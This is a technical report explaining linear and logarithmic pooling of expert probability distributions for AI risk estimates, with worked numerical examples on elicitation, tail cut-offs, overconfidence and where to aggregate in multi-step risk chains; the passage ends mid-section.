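# Linear and Logarithmic Pooling of Expert Probability Distributions, and What an AI Risk Report Should Disclose

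## What it means to combine expert probability distributions

Opinion pooling combines several experts' probabilities for the same uncertain matter into one set of probabilities by a stated formula. Governments, safety regulators and companies need it when they want one risk figure and their experts disagree. The two standard formulas give each expert a weight, which is that expert's share of influence, and the weights sum to one. The linear pool takes the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. The logarithmic pool raises each probability to the power of its expert's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales the products so that they sum to one. The two formulas can produce figures several times apart from the same answers, and a reader who sees only the final figure in a report on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) cannot tell which formula produced it.

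### Why analysts ask experts

An insurer can estimate how often drivers crash by counting past crashes, but an analyst estimating the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid has few or no past cases to count. According to *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a paper on expert forecasts of ice-sheet loss and sea-level rise, analysts of nuclear accidents, earthquakes and volcanoes have always worked with too little data and unvalidated models, and have relied on experts' probabilities for over 50 years. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* also describes formal questioning of experts as one of the few options when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence.

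Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* defines expert elicitation as seeking carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity or process in their own field, often as probability distributions. Morgan adds that elicitation is not a low-cost substitute for doing the science.

In practice, elicitation follows a protocol, such as IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adopts. Each expert first studies the risk model alone and privately estimates every parameter, with written reasons. The experts then discuss their results, especially where they disagree, and each gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first. The protocol does not require consensus, so the panel may still end with several different estimates, which is why the aggregation step needs a formula.

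Pooling presupposes that some people know enough to make informed predictions. Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) separates topics on which somebody has that knowledge from topics on which nobody does, and it lists overconfidence among the persistent problems. AI may be a topic of the second kind. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, records a worry that elicitation may not carry over to AI risk because few people know both AI development and the field where the harm would occur, experts are scarce in general, and the procedures are expensive. If the panel is guessing, the pooled figure is also a guess, whichever formula is used.

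### What a distribution adds to a single number

Suppose an analyst asks an expert how much a certain kind of AI-enabled fraud will cost a country next year, and the expert answers "$10 million". The expert might be nearly sure of that figure, or might think $1 million and $200 million are also quite possible. An expert distribution removes this ambiguity because it gives the expert's probabilities for all the values the quantity could take.

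A simple version appears in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts. For each risk, every expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert might put 40, 30, 20, 8 and 2 points on them. If the survey had asked only for the most likely level, it would have recorded "negligible". The full answer also gives a 2% chance of catastrophe and a 10% chance of severe harm or worse. That 10% is an exceedance probability, the probability that a quantity is larger than a stated threshold. The answer is a full distribution only if the levels cover every possible value. After pilot testing, the survey's designers raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, but the severe level still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion belonged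 to neither.

For a quantity measured in dollars or deaths, analysts usually summarise the distribution with a few numbers. The median is the value with half the probability on each side. The 95th percentile is the value that the quantity has a 5% chance of exceeding. The mean is the average of the possible values, weighted by probability. The tail is the part of the distribution far above the median, where rare and severe outcomes lie.

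These numbers can be far apart. Suppose the fraud expert gives a median of $10 million and a 95th percentile of $200 million, and the analyst fits a lognormal curve to them (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, common for quantities that range over several powers of ten). The mean is then about $52 million, five times the median, and the curve puts the chance of a smaller loss at roughly 82%. The mean is so high because a small chance of enormous losses adds more to the average than a large chance of modest ones. Nuclear analysts measure how uncertain an expert claims to be by the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, which they call the error factor and which is 20 in this example.

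### Two rules applied to three experts

The rules are easiest to see with a yes/no question. Three experts estimate the probability of a given AI incident within the next year. Expert A says 10%, B says 1%, and C says 0.1%. Each has a weight of one third.

The linear pool is the plain average:

(10% + 1% + 0.1%) / 3 = 11.1% / 3 = 3.7%

The 3.7% can be read as the chance of the incident if we pick one of the three experts at random and adopt that expert's probability. Some AI risk studies compute their results this way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a simulation in which each run draws one expert, all with equal chance, and takes every input from that expert. Together the runs form a mixture distribution, in the paper's terminology, which is another name for the linear pool.

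The logarithmic pool takes two steps, which Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, set out for any number of possible outcomes. Take the geometric average of the experts' probabilities for each outcome (with three equally weighted experts, the cube root of the product), then rescale so that the results sum to one:

- The incident happens: ∛(0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001) = 0.0100
- The incident does not happen: ∛(0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999) = 0.9619
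- The sum is 0.9719, so the pooled probability is 0.0100 / 0.9719 = 0.0103, or about 1.03%

There is a shortcut through odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so the three experts' odds are 0.1111, 0.0101 and 0.0010. Their geometric mean is 0.0104, and turning that back into a probability (0.0104 / 1.0104) gives 1.03% again. The two routes agree because rescaling divides both outcomes by the same number, and the number cancels when one outcome is divided by the other. In general, for a yes/no event with expert probabilities pᵢ and weights wᵢ:

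- Linear pool: p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ
- Logarithmic pool: p / (1 − p) = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)]^w₁ × … × [pₙ / (1 − pₙ)]^wₙ

The geometric mean is an ordinary average on a logarithmic scale. The experts' odds are roughly 1 to 10, 1 to 100 and 1 to 1,000, which are evenly spaced on that scale, so their average is about 1 to 100. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* accordingly describes the logarithmic pool as an average of the experts' evidence.

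Changing one answer at a time shows what drives each result.

| Experts' answers | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 1%, 0.1% | 3.70% | 1.03% |
| 20%, 1%, 0.1% | 7.03% | 1.34% |
| 10%, 1%, 0.01% | 3.67% | 0.48% |

If expert A doubles the highest estimate, the linear pool nearly doubles, while the logarithmic pool rises by less than a third. If expert C cuts the lowest estimate to a tenth of its value, the linear pool hardly changes, while the logarithmic pool falls by more than half.

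The choice of rule matters much less when the experts give moderate probabilities. In Dietrich and List's example, the members of a climate panel give 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and both rules return 0.5. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) begins with three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. The linear pool gives 50% and the logarithmic pool 48.9%. The gap between the rules is larger when the probabilities are close to zero and differ by factors of ten, as they usually do for rare disasters.

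Dietrich and List trace the linear pool to a 1961 paper by the statistician Stone, "or even Laplace". Faria and Smith (1997), in *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*, credit Bacharach with introducing the logarithmic pool in the 1970s. Its main theory came in the 1980s. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain conditions the logarithmic pool is the only formula that gives the same result whether a group pools its opinions before or after learning shared evidence. Genest and Zidek (1986) reviewed the whole field in *Combining Probability Distributions*.

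### One expert's uncertainty and the panel's disagreement

A risk estimate can be uncertain because individual experts are unsure, which makes their distributions wide, or because the experts disagree, however sure each of them is. This report calls that disagreement panel spread. Pooling combines both kinds of uncertainty, and readers cannot separate them using the pooled figure alone.

Suppose two experts on one panel both give an event a 50% chance, while on another panel one expert says 1% and the other says 99%. If the experts are weighted equally, the linear and logarithmic pools both give 50% for each panel. The experts on the first panel agree that they do not know. Those on the second are each almost certain, at least one of them is badly wrong, and it would be useful to find out what evidence or assumption separates them. A policymaker who receives only "50%" cannot tell which panel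 produced it.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) uses risk analyst Paté-Cornell's scale for risk analyses. At Level 1, the lowest, the analyst only identifies the worst case. At Level 5, the analyst presents a family of risk curves, which give the probability of each level of harm and the confidence in those probabilities. Drawing a separate curve for each expert is one way to show disagreement between experts at Level 5.

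### Events, frequencies and losses

AI risk reports mix several kinds of quantity, and the pooling rules apply to each a little differently.

For a single event, such as "a major AI-enabled attack on a hospital network occurs in the next five years", each expert gives one probability between 0 and 1, which has no median or 95th percentile. An annual frequency is the expected number of events per year and can be larger than one. A loss is an amount of money or a count of deaths. For a frequency or a loss, each expert gives a whole distribution, and pooling them produces another distribution with its own mean and percentiles.

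Frequency and probability are easy to confuse because they are almost equal for rare events. If events arrive independently at a steady rate of 0.01 per year, the chance of at least one in a year is 0.995%, or almost 1%. At a rate of two per year, that chance is about 86%, so it would be wrong to use the frequency as the probability.

An expert can also be uncertain about a probability and express that uncertainty as a distribution. The cybersecurity model described above represents each expert's estimate of a probability by a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1. For a bet on a single event, only the mean of this distribution matters. An expert who considers 0.1% and 10% equally likely to be the right probability should bet as if the probability were 5.05%.

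When experts give distributions for a loss, the analyst can take a shortcut and average their values at each quantile, for example by averaging everyone's medians and then everyone's 95th percentiles. This is quantile averaging, which is neither linear nor logarithmic pooling. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* compares it with the linear pool and reports mixed evidence on which performs better. In the primer's linear pool, the analyst fits a distribution to each expert's answers, draws samples from every distribution and combines the samples. Elkin and Pettigrew pool only probabilities. For a group's estimate of a distance, they would pool the members' probabilities for each possible distance and then take the mean of the result. The same steps work for a loss in dollars, with densities (probability per unit of value) in place of probabilities.

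### The decisions a report's author faces

An author who wants one risk figure from a panel has to settle the following, in roughly this order:

1. What form the experts' answers take, and how to turn them into distributions that a formula can combine.
2. Which pools to compute, and whether to report the mean, the median, the 95th percentile or all of them.
3. The aggregation point, meaning the stage of a multi-step risk calculation at which to combine the experts.
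4. Which rule to prefer, given its mathematical properties and the decision that the figure will serve.
5. What the record of past forecasts says about the accuracy of each rule, and whether every expert gets the same weight.
6. Whether to publish each expert's judgment beside the pooled result.
7. Which of these choices to state in the report, and in how much detail.

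## Preparing the experts' answers for pooling

An analyst can apply linear or logarithmic pooling to any numbers, even when the experts answered different questions or the analyst had to guess the upper end of a distribution. The analyst therefore has several choices to make before choosing a pooling rule, and some of them change the final figure as much as the choice of rule does.

### One question for the whole panel

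Suppose an analyst asks two experts for the risk of "a major AI-enabled cyberattack". The first answers 10%, thinking of the next five years, and the second answers 3%, thinking of the coming year. Their average, 6.5%, is meaningless because the answers cover different periods. If attacks arrive at a steady rate, 10% over five years is about 2.1% a year, and 3% a year is about 14% over five years, so the second expert thinks the risk is higher despite giving the lower number. But a steady rate is a poor assumption for a technology that changes within months, so it is safer to ask the experts again, specifying the period, than to convert their answers.

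Besides the period, the question has to fix the event (how much damage counts as "major", and in which country), the unit and the conditions. Mismatched units are harder to notice. One expert may give a range for the average loss per attack, while another gives a range for the loss from a single attack, which is much wider because losses vary from attack to attack. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, its estimates cover only the uncertainty about the average, so they probably understate the total risk when a few attacks cause most of the damage.

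Conditions matter most when a risk runs through several steps. Each expert should estimate the probability of the third step assuming that the first two have succeeded. Experts who overlook this will lower their estimate for the third step to allow for the chance that the attackers never got that far, and multiplying the steps' probabilities then counts that chance twice.

Experts also leave questions blank. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed for this when it asked a panel how often the pipes and vessels that hold a reactor's coolant break. In NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008), panelists could skip minor components if they thought the rest made up at least 80% of the total frequency. Each panelist stated the share covered, and the analysts scaled the answers up to match, so they multiplied an answer covering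 85% by 1/0.85, or 1.18. Without an adjustment like this, an expert who considered only half of the causes would seem to expect fewer breaks than they actually did.

### From three percentiles to a full distribution

Few experts can draw a whole probability curve, so analysts usually ask for a low, a middle and a high value, and treat them as the 5th percentile, the median and the 95th percentile. Both pools need a probability or density at every value, so the analyst has to assume a shape for the distribution.

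With a lognormal shape, the natural logarithm of the quantity follows a normal curve with centre μ and standard deviation σ. Two percentiles are enough to determine it:

- μ = ln(median)
- σ = ln(95th percentile / median) / 1.645
- mean = median × exp(σ² / 2)

We divide by 1.645 because a normal curve's 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above its centre. The fraud expert's error factor is 20, so σ = ln(20) / 1.645 = 1.82, and the mean is $10 million × exp(1.82² / 2), or about $52 million.

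A lognormal is symmetric on the logarithmic scale, so if the 95th percentile is 20 times the median, the 5th percentile must be a twentieth of the median, which here is $0.5 million. If the expert instead said $5 million, no lognormal fits all three answers, and the usual solution is a split lognormal. The analyst fits one lognormal to the median and the 5th percentile (σ = ln(2) / 1.645 = 0.42) and another to the median and the 95th (σ = 1.82), then uses the first below the median and the second above it. Each half holds 50% of the probability, so the combined curve matches all three answers.

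The mean of the split curve is about $54 million, hardly different from before, because small losses add little to an average. The upper half of the curve determines nearly all of the mean, so an analyst who fits a single lognormal to the lower half can get the mean badly wrong. For an expert with a 5th percentile of $0.1 million, a median of $10 million and a 95th percentile of $30 million, the split lognormal has a mean of about $10.6 million. A single lognormal through the two lower answers has a mean of about $500 million, far above the $30 million that the expert gave only a 5% chance of exceeding.

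Before fitting a distribution, the analyst should check what the expert meant by each number. "Best guess" could be the median or the mode (the most likely value). NRC took it as the median, while *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes it as the mode. If the fraud expert's $10 million is a mode and the 95th percentile is still $200 million, the lognormal's median becomes $33 million and its mean $60 million.

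The range needs the same check, because under the IDEA protocol the experts state how sure they are that the truth lies within it. Suppose an expert gives a median of $10 million and a high value of $60 million, with 80% confidence in the range. The high value is then the 90th percentile, provided the other 20% is split evenly between the two ends. The 90th percentile lies 1.282 standard deviations above the median on the log scale, so σ = ln(6) / 1.282 = 1.40, and the 95th percentile is about $100 million. Entering $60 million as the 95th percentile would understate that percentile by 40%.

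When the uncertain quantity is itself a probability, the lognormal can include impossible values. With a median of 0.2 and a 95th percentile of 0.8, it places about 3% of its probability above 1. A beta distribution avoids this because it covers only values from 0 to 1.

### The part of the tail that nobody asked about

In the lognormal for the fraud expert, the top 5% of outcomes contributes 57% of the mean. The expert said only where that region starts. Everything else about it comes from the assumed shape and any cut-off the analyst imposes on the upper tail.

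The table shows the mean for two experts who share a median of $10 million but have different 95th percentiles. At each cut-off, the analyst moves all the probability above it onto the cut-off value.

| Cut-off | Mean if the 95th percentile is $200 million | Mean if the 95th percentile is $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $52 million | $68 billion |
| 99.9th percentile | $50 million | $13 billion |
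| 99th percentile | $43 million | $3.8 billion |
| 95th percentile | $33 million | $0.9 billion |

A reader could accept any of these figures for the first expert, whose error factor is 20, but the second expert's error factor is 1,000, so the mean depends almost entirely on a decision that the expert did not make.

The shape of the curve also affects the mean, especially at large error factors. NRC computed means for several curves with the same median and 95th percentile, including the split lognormal and the split log-triangular (a triangle on the logarithmic scale). The plausible means differed by less than 30% at error factors below 20, and by less than a factor of two at error factors below 50. At an error factor of 1,000, the split lognormal's mean was 28 times that of the split log-triangular.

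NRC chose the 99.9th percentile as its cut-off, a sensible compromise but still a convention, and used it only to calculate means. Its analysts did not want the extreme tail to dominate. They also rejected a cut-off just above the 95th percentile because it would have turned each panelist's high value into an absolute maximum, which they had not asked the panelists for.

Some distributions, such as the PERT, have a built-in cut-off. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses the PERT, a stretched beta distribution, for quantities other than probabilities. The fitting procedure chooses the PERT's upper bound, so an analyst who uses it cuts the tail without entering a cut-off, and readers need to know where the curve ends. When the error factor is large, it is better to ask the experts for a 99th percentile as well, or to report the mean under two cut-offs.

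### Overconfidence

People's ranges tend to be too narrow. According to a 1990 handbook on expert judgment by Meyer and Booker, cited by NRC, ranges meant to contain the truth 90% of the time contain it only about 30% to 70% of the time.

An analyst can correct for this by reading the expert's high value as a lower percentile. If a 90% range really deserves only 50% confidence, its upper end is the 75th percentile, which lies 0.674 standard deviations above the centre. NRC's formula for the corrected error factor is then

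corrected error factor = (original error factor)^(1.645 / k)

where k is the number of standard deviations for the percentile that the high value now represents. For 50% confidence the exponent is 2.44.

Because the correction raises the error factor to a power, it widens the range most for experts who already gave wide ranges. For an expert with a median of $10 million and an error factor of 3, the 95th percentile rises fivefold, from $30 million to about $146 million. For the fraud expert, whose error factor is 20, it rises by a factor of 74, from $200 million to about $15 billion. Yet the expert with the narrower range is more likely to be overconfident.

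NRC therefore tried milder corrections. One widened the ranges only of panelists who had given narrow ones. Another raised every error factor below the panel's geometric average to that average. The strongest uniform correction produced frequencies for mid-sized breaks well above what operating experience supported, and NRC's baseline calculation used the panelists' ranges as given. That also seems the right default for AI risks, where there is even less experience to check a correction against. A corrected figure can appear next to the uncorrected one, but should not silently replace it.

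### Answers of exactly zero

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the logarithmic pool is zero wherever any expert's probability is zero, while the linear pool keeps every value that at least one expert finds plausible. If three equally weighted experts give 10%, 1% and 0%, the linear pool is 3.67% and the logarithmic pool is 0%. Similarly, an answer of 100% makes the logarithmic pool 100%, unless another expert says 0%, in which case the pool is undefined.

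Analysts often replace the zero with a small number, but the logarithmic pool then depends on which number they choose. It is 0.48% if they use 0.01% and 0.10% if they use 0.0001%. The linear pool is 3.67% in both cases.

The analyst should first find out what the expert meant by the zero. The expert may believe the event is impossible, may have meant "too small to bother with", or may have used a form that accepts only whole percentages. In the last two cases, the expert can supply a nonzero probability. If an expert insists that the event is impossible, the analyst has to decide whether one person may veto the rest of the panel. Replacing the zero with an arbitrary floor in a logarithmic pool conceals that decision.

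Fitted curves with limited ranges also introduce zeros. Suppose one expert's curve runs from $1 million to $20 million and another's from $10 million to $500 million. The logarithmic pool of the two covers only $10 million to $20 million, so it excludes the second expert's worst cases. Cutting off the tails before pooling causes the same problem, because the logarithmic pool then ends at the lowest cut-off on the panel. Pooling the full curves and cutting the tail afterwards is safer.

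Every change to an answer should be logged with the original value, the new value, the reason, and whether the expert agreed. For example, NRC staff filled in missing ranges and then required the panelists to verify the additions or supply their own. One panelist had given only overall figures for pipe breaks in one type of reactor, and the staff divided them among the piping systems by the number of welds. The published study states that he never confirmed this division.

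### Where in the chain to pool

Many AI risk models multiply the probabilities of several steps, such as an attacker getting into a network, installing malicious code, and then causing damage. The analyst can either multiply each expert's probabilities together and pool the results, or pool the experts' probabilities for each step and multiply the pooled values.

Take a chain of three steps and two equally weighted experts. Expert A gives 0.5 at every step and expert B gives 0.1.

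- Linear, at the end: A's chain is 0.5³ = 0.125 and B's is 0.1³ = 0.001. Their average is 0.063.
- Linear, step by step: each step averages to 0.3, and 0.3³ = 0.027.
- Logarithmic, at the end: the odds are 0.1429 and 0.0010. Their geometric mean is 0.0120, which is a probability of about 0.012.
- Logarithmic, step by step: the odds at each step are 1 and 0.111. Their geometric mean is 0.333, which is a probability of 0.25, and 0.25³ is about 0.016.

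With the linear pool, pooling step by step cuts the answer by more than half. This happens because the result, 0.3³, is the average of the eight products we get by choosing one expert's probability at each step. Two of these are the experts' own answers, 0.125 and 0.001. The other six are hybrids that match nobody's view on the panel, such as A's probabilities for the first two steps and B's for the third (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025). A's probabilities are consistently higher than B's, perhaps because A thinks attackers are more capable in general, and mixing the two experts afresh at each step loses this pattern.

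The underestimate from pooling the steps first grows with the length of the chain. With five steps, linearly pooling the experts' final probabilities gives 6.4 times the figure from pooling each step first, and with ten steps it gives 83 times. Pooling the steps first can also give too high a figure. If A gives 0.5 and then 0.1, and B gives 0.1 and then 0.5, each expert's chain comes to 0.05, but pooling the steps first gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

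The logarithmic pool is less sensitive to the order of pooling and multiplying. The geometric mean of the products equals the product of the geometric means, so the order matters only because of the rescaling. Rescaling raises a pooled probability more when the probabilities are moderate (as at each step here) than when they are small (as at the end), so pooling step by step gives a somewhat higher result in this example. It also understates the difference between the two rules. Their results differ by a factor of 5.3 when the analyst pools at the end of the chain, but only by 1.7 when the analyst pools each step first.

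NRC pooled its panelists' final results rather than their answers to each question. The twelve panelists had approached the questions in different ways, and not all had answered every one, so pooling question by question would have produced an inconsistent set of answers. The AI cybersecurity simulation that takes every input in a run from one expert also keeps each expert's answers together.

A similar problem arises inside each expert's own chain when the steps have ranges. Suppose an expert gives each of three steps a median of 0.1 and an error factor of 3, and the analyst fits lognormals. If the expert's errors at the three steps are independent, the error factor of the product is about 6.7. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 27. The median is 0.001 in both cases, but the 95th percentile is 0.0067 in the first and 0.027 in the second. The analyst should therefore ask each expert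 whether being wrong about one step would mean being wrong in the same direction about the others.

Pooling at the end takes a lot of expert time because every expert has to answer every question, including those outside their own field. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* keeps the same experts for a whole model and estimates that one risk model takes up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare mix of expertise. For a biological attack, the person who can judge the laboratory work may know nothing about how an attacker would obtain the materials, and forcing that person to guess completes the chain without improving it.

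If specialists have to cover separate steps, the analyst can still preserve some of the pattern by asking for estimates conditional on the shared cause. In the cyberattack chain, each specialist could estimate their step twice, once for a skilled attacker and once for an unskilled one. If every step comes out at 0.5 for the skilled attacker and 0.1 for the unskilled one, and the two are equally likely, the analyst should multiply the steps separately for each attacker and then average the two products. That gives 0.063 again, while averaging over the attacker's skill at each step before multiplying gives 0.027.

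## Computing both pools and comparing the mean and the tail

Suppose two experts estimate the yearly frequency of a type of accident. Expert A's median is 10⁻⁴, or once in 10,000 years, and expert B's is 10⁻⁶, or once in a million years. Both have an error factor of 10, so A's 95th percentile is 10⁻³ and B's is 10⁻⁵. The analyst gives each expert a weight of one half and fits a lognormal to each set of answers. Both curves have σ = ln(10) / 1.645 = 1.40, so each mean is exp(1.40² / 2) = 2.66 times its median.

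| | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Chance that the frequency exceeds 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 5% |
| Expert B | 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00004% |
| Linear pool | 10⁻⁵ | 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5% |
| Logarithmic pool | 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.05% |

The pools have the same median, so an author who reports only the median would see no difference between them. But the linear pool's mean is five times higher, its 95th percentile is six times higher, and its chance of a frequency above 10⁻³ is 50 times higher.

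### Computing the linear pool

When a quantity can take any value in a range, the linear pool averages the experts' densities at each value x:

f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

It is usually easier to average the cumulative curves, which show the probability that the quantity is no larger than x. The analyst

1. lists possible frequencies, evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale, from far below the lowest expert's range to far above the highest expert's;
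2. finds each expert's cumulative probability at each frequency;
3. takes the weighted average of these probabilities;
4. reads the percentiles from the averaged curve.

A few points on the averaged curve can be checked by hand. The frequency 10⁻⁵ is A's 5th percentile and B's 95th, so the average there is 50%, and 10⁻⁵ is the pool's median. At 6.0 × 10⁻⁴, A's curve is at 90% and B's is almost at 100%, so the average is about 95%. At 10⁻³, the two curves average 97.5%, which leaves a 2.5% chance of a higher frequency.

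The mean of a linear pool can be calculated without the curve, because it is the weighted average of the experts' means (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022, *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*). Here it is (2.66 × 10⁻⁴ + 2.66 × 10⁻⁶) / 2 = 1.35 × 10⁻⁴. A's answer accounts for 99% of that figure. If B had said once in a billion years, the pooled mean would still be 1.33 × 10⁻⁴.

Sampling works for curves of any shape. As in the AI cybersecurity simulation, each draw comes from one expert, picked with probability equal to that expert's weight. After 10,000 draws in this example, the sample mean has a standard error of about 4%. With larger error factors, the mean depends on a few huge values, so estimating it takes many more draws. A common mistake is to draw one value from each expert and average the two. This gives the correct mean, but here the median would be about five times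 too high and the 95th percentile too low.

The linear pool of two lognormals is not a lognormal. On the logarithmic scale, this one has two peaks, one around each expert's median. A reader who fitted a lognormal to its median and 95th percentile would calculate a mean of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 60% too high, so the mean has to be calculated directly from the pool.

### Computing the logarithmic pool

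The logarithmic pool multiplies the densities, each raised to its weight, and divides by a constant c:

f(x) = f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂ × … × fₙ(x)^wₙ / c

Here c is the area under the product, so dividing by it makes the total probability one. *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions* (De Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2018) extends a proof that this area is finite to cover any number of experts. The rescaling therefore works as long as the experts' curves overlap somewhere.

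The next table shows the effect of multiplication at three frequencies. It gives each curve's height on the logarithmic scale as a fraction of the peak height of an expert's curve.

| Frequency | A | B | Linear pool | Product before rescaling | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.004 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 0.004 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

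At each expert's median, the other expert's density is close to zero, so the product of the two densities is small. The product is largest halfway between the medians, where both densities are moderate, so the logarithmic pool peaks where the linear pool dips.

For lognormals there is a closed form. Koliander and colleagues give it for normal distributions, and it carries over because the logarithm of a lognormal quantity is normal. If expert i has median mᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ on the logarithmic scale, the pool is a lognormal with

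- 1/σ² = w₁/σ₁² + … + wₙ/σₙ²
- ln(median) = σ² × [w₁ ln(m₁)/σ₁² + … + wₙ ln(mₙ)/σₙ²]
- mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

In the example both experts have σ = 1.40, so the logarithmic pool does too. Its median is the geometric mean of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, which is 10⁻⁵. Its mean is 2.66 × 10⁻⁵ and its 95th percentile is 10⁻⁴. The threshold of 10⁻³ is 100 times the median, or ln(100) / 1.40 = 3.29 standard deviations above it on the log scale, so the probability of exceeding the threshold is 0.05%.

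For other shapes, such as the split lognormal, the analyst can multiply the densities at closely spaced values, add up the products to get c, and divide each product by c. The pooled distribution is the same whether the densities are per unit of frequency or per unit of its logarithm. Switching scales multiplies every expert's density at a given value by the same factor, and because the weights sum to one, the pooled density is multiplied by that factor too.

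Picking an expert at random and drawing a value from their distribution samples the linear pool. To sample the logarithmic pool, you can keep each value drawn this way with a probability equal to the geometric average of the experts' densities at that value divided by their arithmetic average. This ratio never exceeds one because a geometric average cannot exceed an arithmetic one. The share of values kept equals c, so it also measures how much the experts' curves overlap. With A and B it is 26%. If their medians were 10,000 times apart instead of 100, it would be 0.4%, a sign that the logarithmic pool is concentrated where neither expert expects the answer to be.

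### What disagreement does to the width and the tail

The linear pool's variance is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means, which is the panel spread. On the logarithmic scale, each expert's variance is 1.96 and the panel spread is 5.30, for a total of 7.26. Disagreement between the experts therefore accounts for 73% of the pool's variance.

*Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024), a study of surveys in which economists spread probabilities over ranges of inflation, uses the same split but cautions that it is valid only if all respondents answer on the same grid. If some use wider ranges than others, the pool's variance is too large and the excess looks like disagreement. The same caution applies to any AI survey that changes its categories between groups of experts.

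*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) and *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) both show that when each expert's stated uncertainty is right, the linear pool of their differing distributions overstates the uncertainty. Human experts' stated uncertainty is rarely right, though, because their ranges tend to be too narrow.

For lognormals, the width of the logarithmic pool does not depend on how far apart the experts' medians are, because the formula for σ does not contain the medians. If both experts had given a median of 10⁻⁵, the logarithmic pool would be the same as it is with medians 100 times apart.

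The logarithmic pool can even give a range more probability than any expert on the panel does. Here it puts 90% between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, the two experts' medians, while each expert and the linear pool put slightly less than 50% there. This may be justified if A and B hold separate pieces of evidence, but not if one of them has misjudged the problem, in which case the truth is more likely to be near one of the medians than between them.

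The linear pool's chance of exceeding any threshold is the weighted average of the experts' chances, so it cannot be lower than any one expert's chance times that expert's weight. A gives a 5% chance of a frequency above 10⁻³ and has half the weight, so the linear pool gives at least 2.5%, whatever B's estimate is. The logarithmic pool has no such lower bound. At high enough thresholds, almost all of the linear pool's tail probability comes from the expert with the heaviest tail.

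### How the gap grows

When all the experts have the same error factor, the linear pool's mean is proportional to the arithmetic mean of their medians, and the logarithmic pool's mean is proportional to the geometric mean, with the same constant. The ratio of the pooled means is therefore the ratio of those two averages. For medians of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, the arithmetic mean is 5.05 × 10⁻⁵ and the geometric mean is 10⁻⁵, so the linear pool's mean is 5.05 times the logarithmic pool's.

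In this table both experts keep an error factor of 10 while their medians move apart.

| A's median divided by B's | Linear mean divided by logarithmic mean | Linear 95th percentile divided by logarithmic | Chance of exceeding A's 95th percentile, linear pool | Same chance, logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 5.05 | 6.0 | 2.5% | 0.05% |
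| 1,000 | 16 | 19 | 2.5% | 0.002% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 60 | 2.5% | 0.00004% |

If the experts differ by a factor of ten, the choice of pooling rule changes the mean by less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty in each expert's own answer. If they differ by a factor of 1,000, the choice matters more than almost anything else in the calculation. The last column falls fastest, so the choice affects a report about rare, severe outcomes more than one about typical years.

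The same pattern appears with a single outlier. If five equally weighted experts all have error factors of 10 and give a median of 10⁻⁶, both pools have a mean of 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. If one of them gives 10⁻³ instead, the linear mean rises 200-fold, to 5.3 × 10⁻⁴, and the logarithmic mean rises fourfold, to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. If that expert gives 10⁻⁹, the linear mean drops by 20% and the logarithmic mean drops to a quarter of its value. One expert with a high estimate can therefore determine the linear mean almost alone, while one with a low estimate can barely change it. The logarithmic mean changes by the same factor in both directions.

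### The more confident expert counts for more

This resistance to outliers holds only when the outlier is no more certain than the rest of the panel. The formula for the logarithmic pool's median divides each expert's weight by σᵢ², so a narrower range gives an expert more influence. If the fifth expert estimates 10⁻⁹ with an error factor of 2, that expert has 73% of the influence on the pool's median, despite a stated weight of 20%, and the median falls by a factor of about 160.

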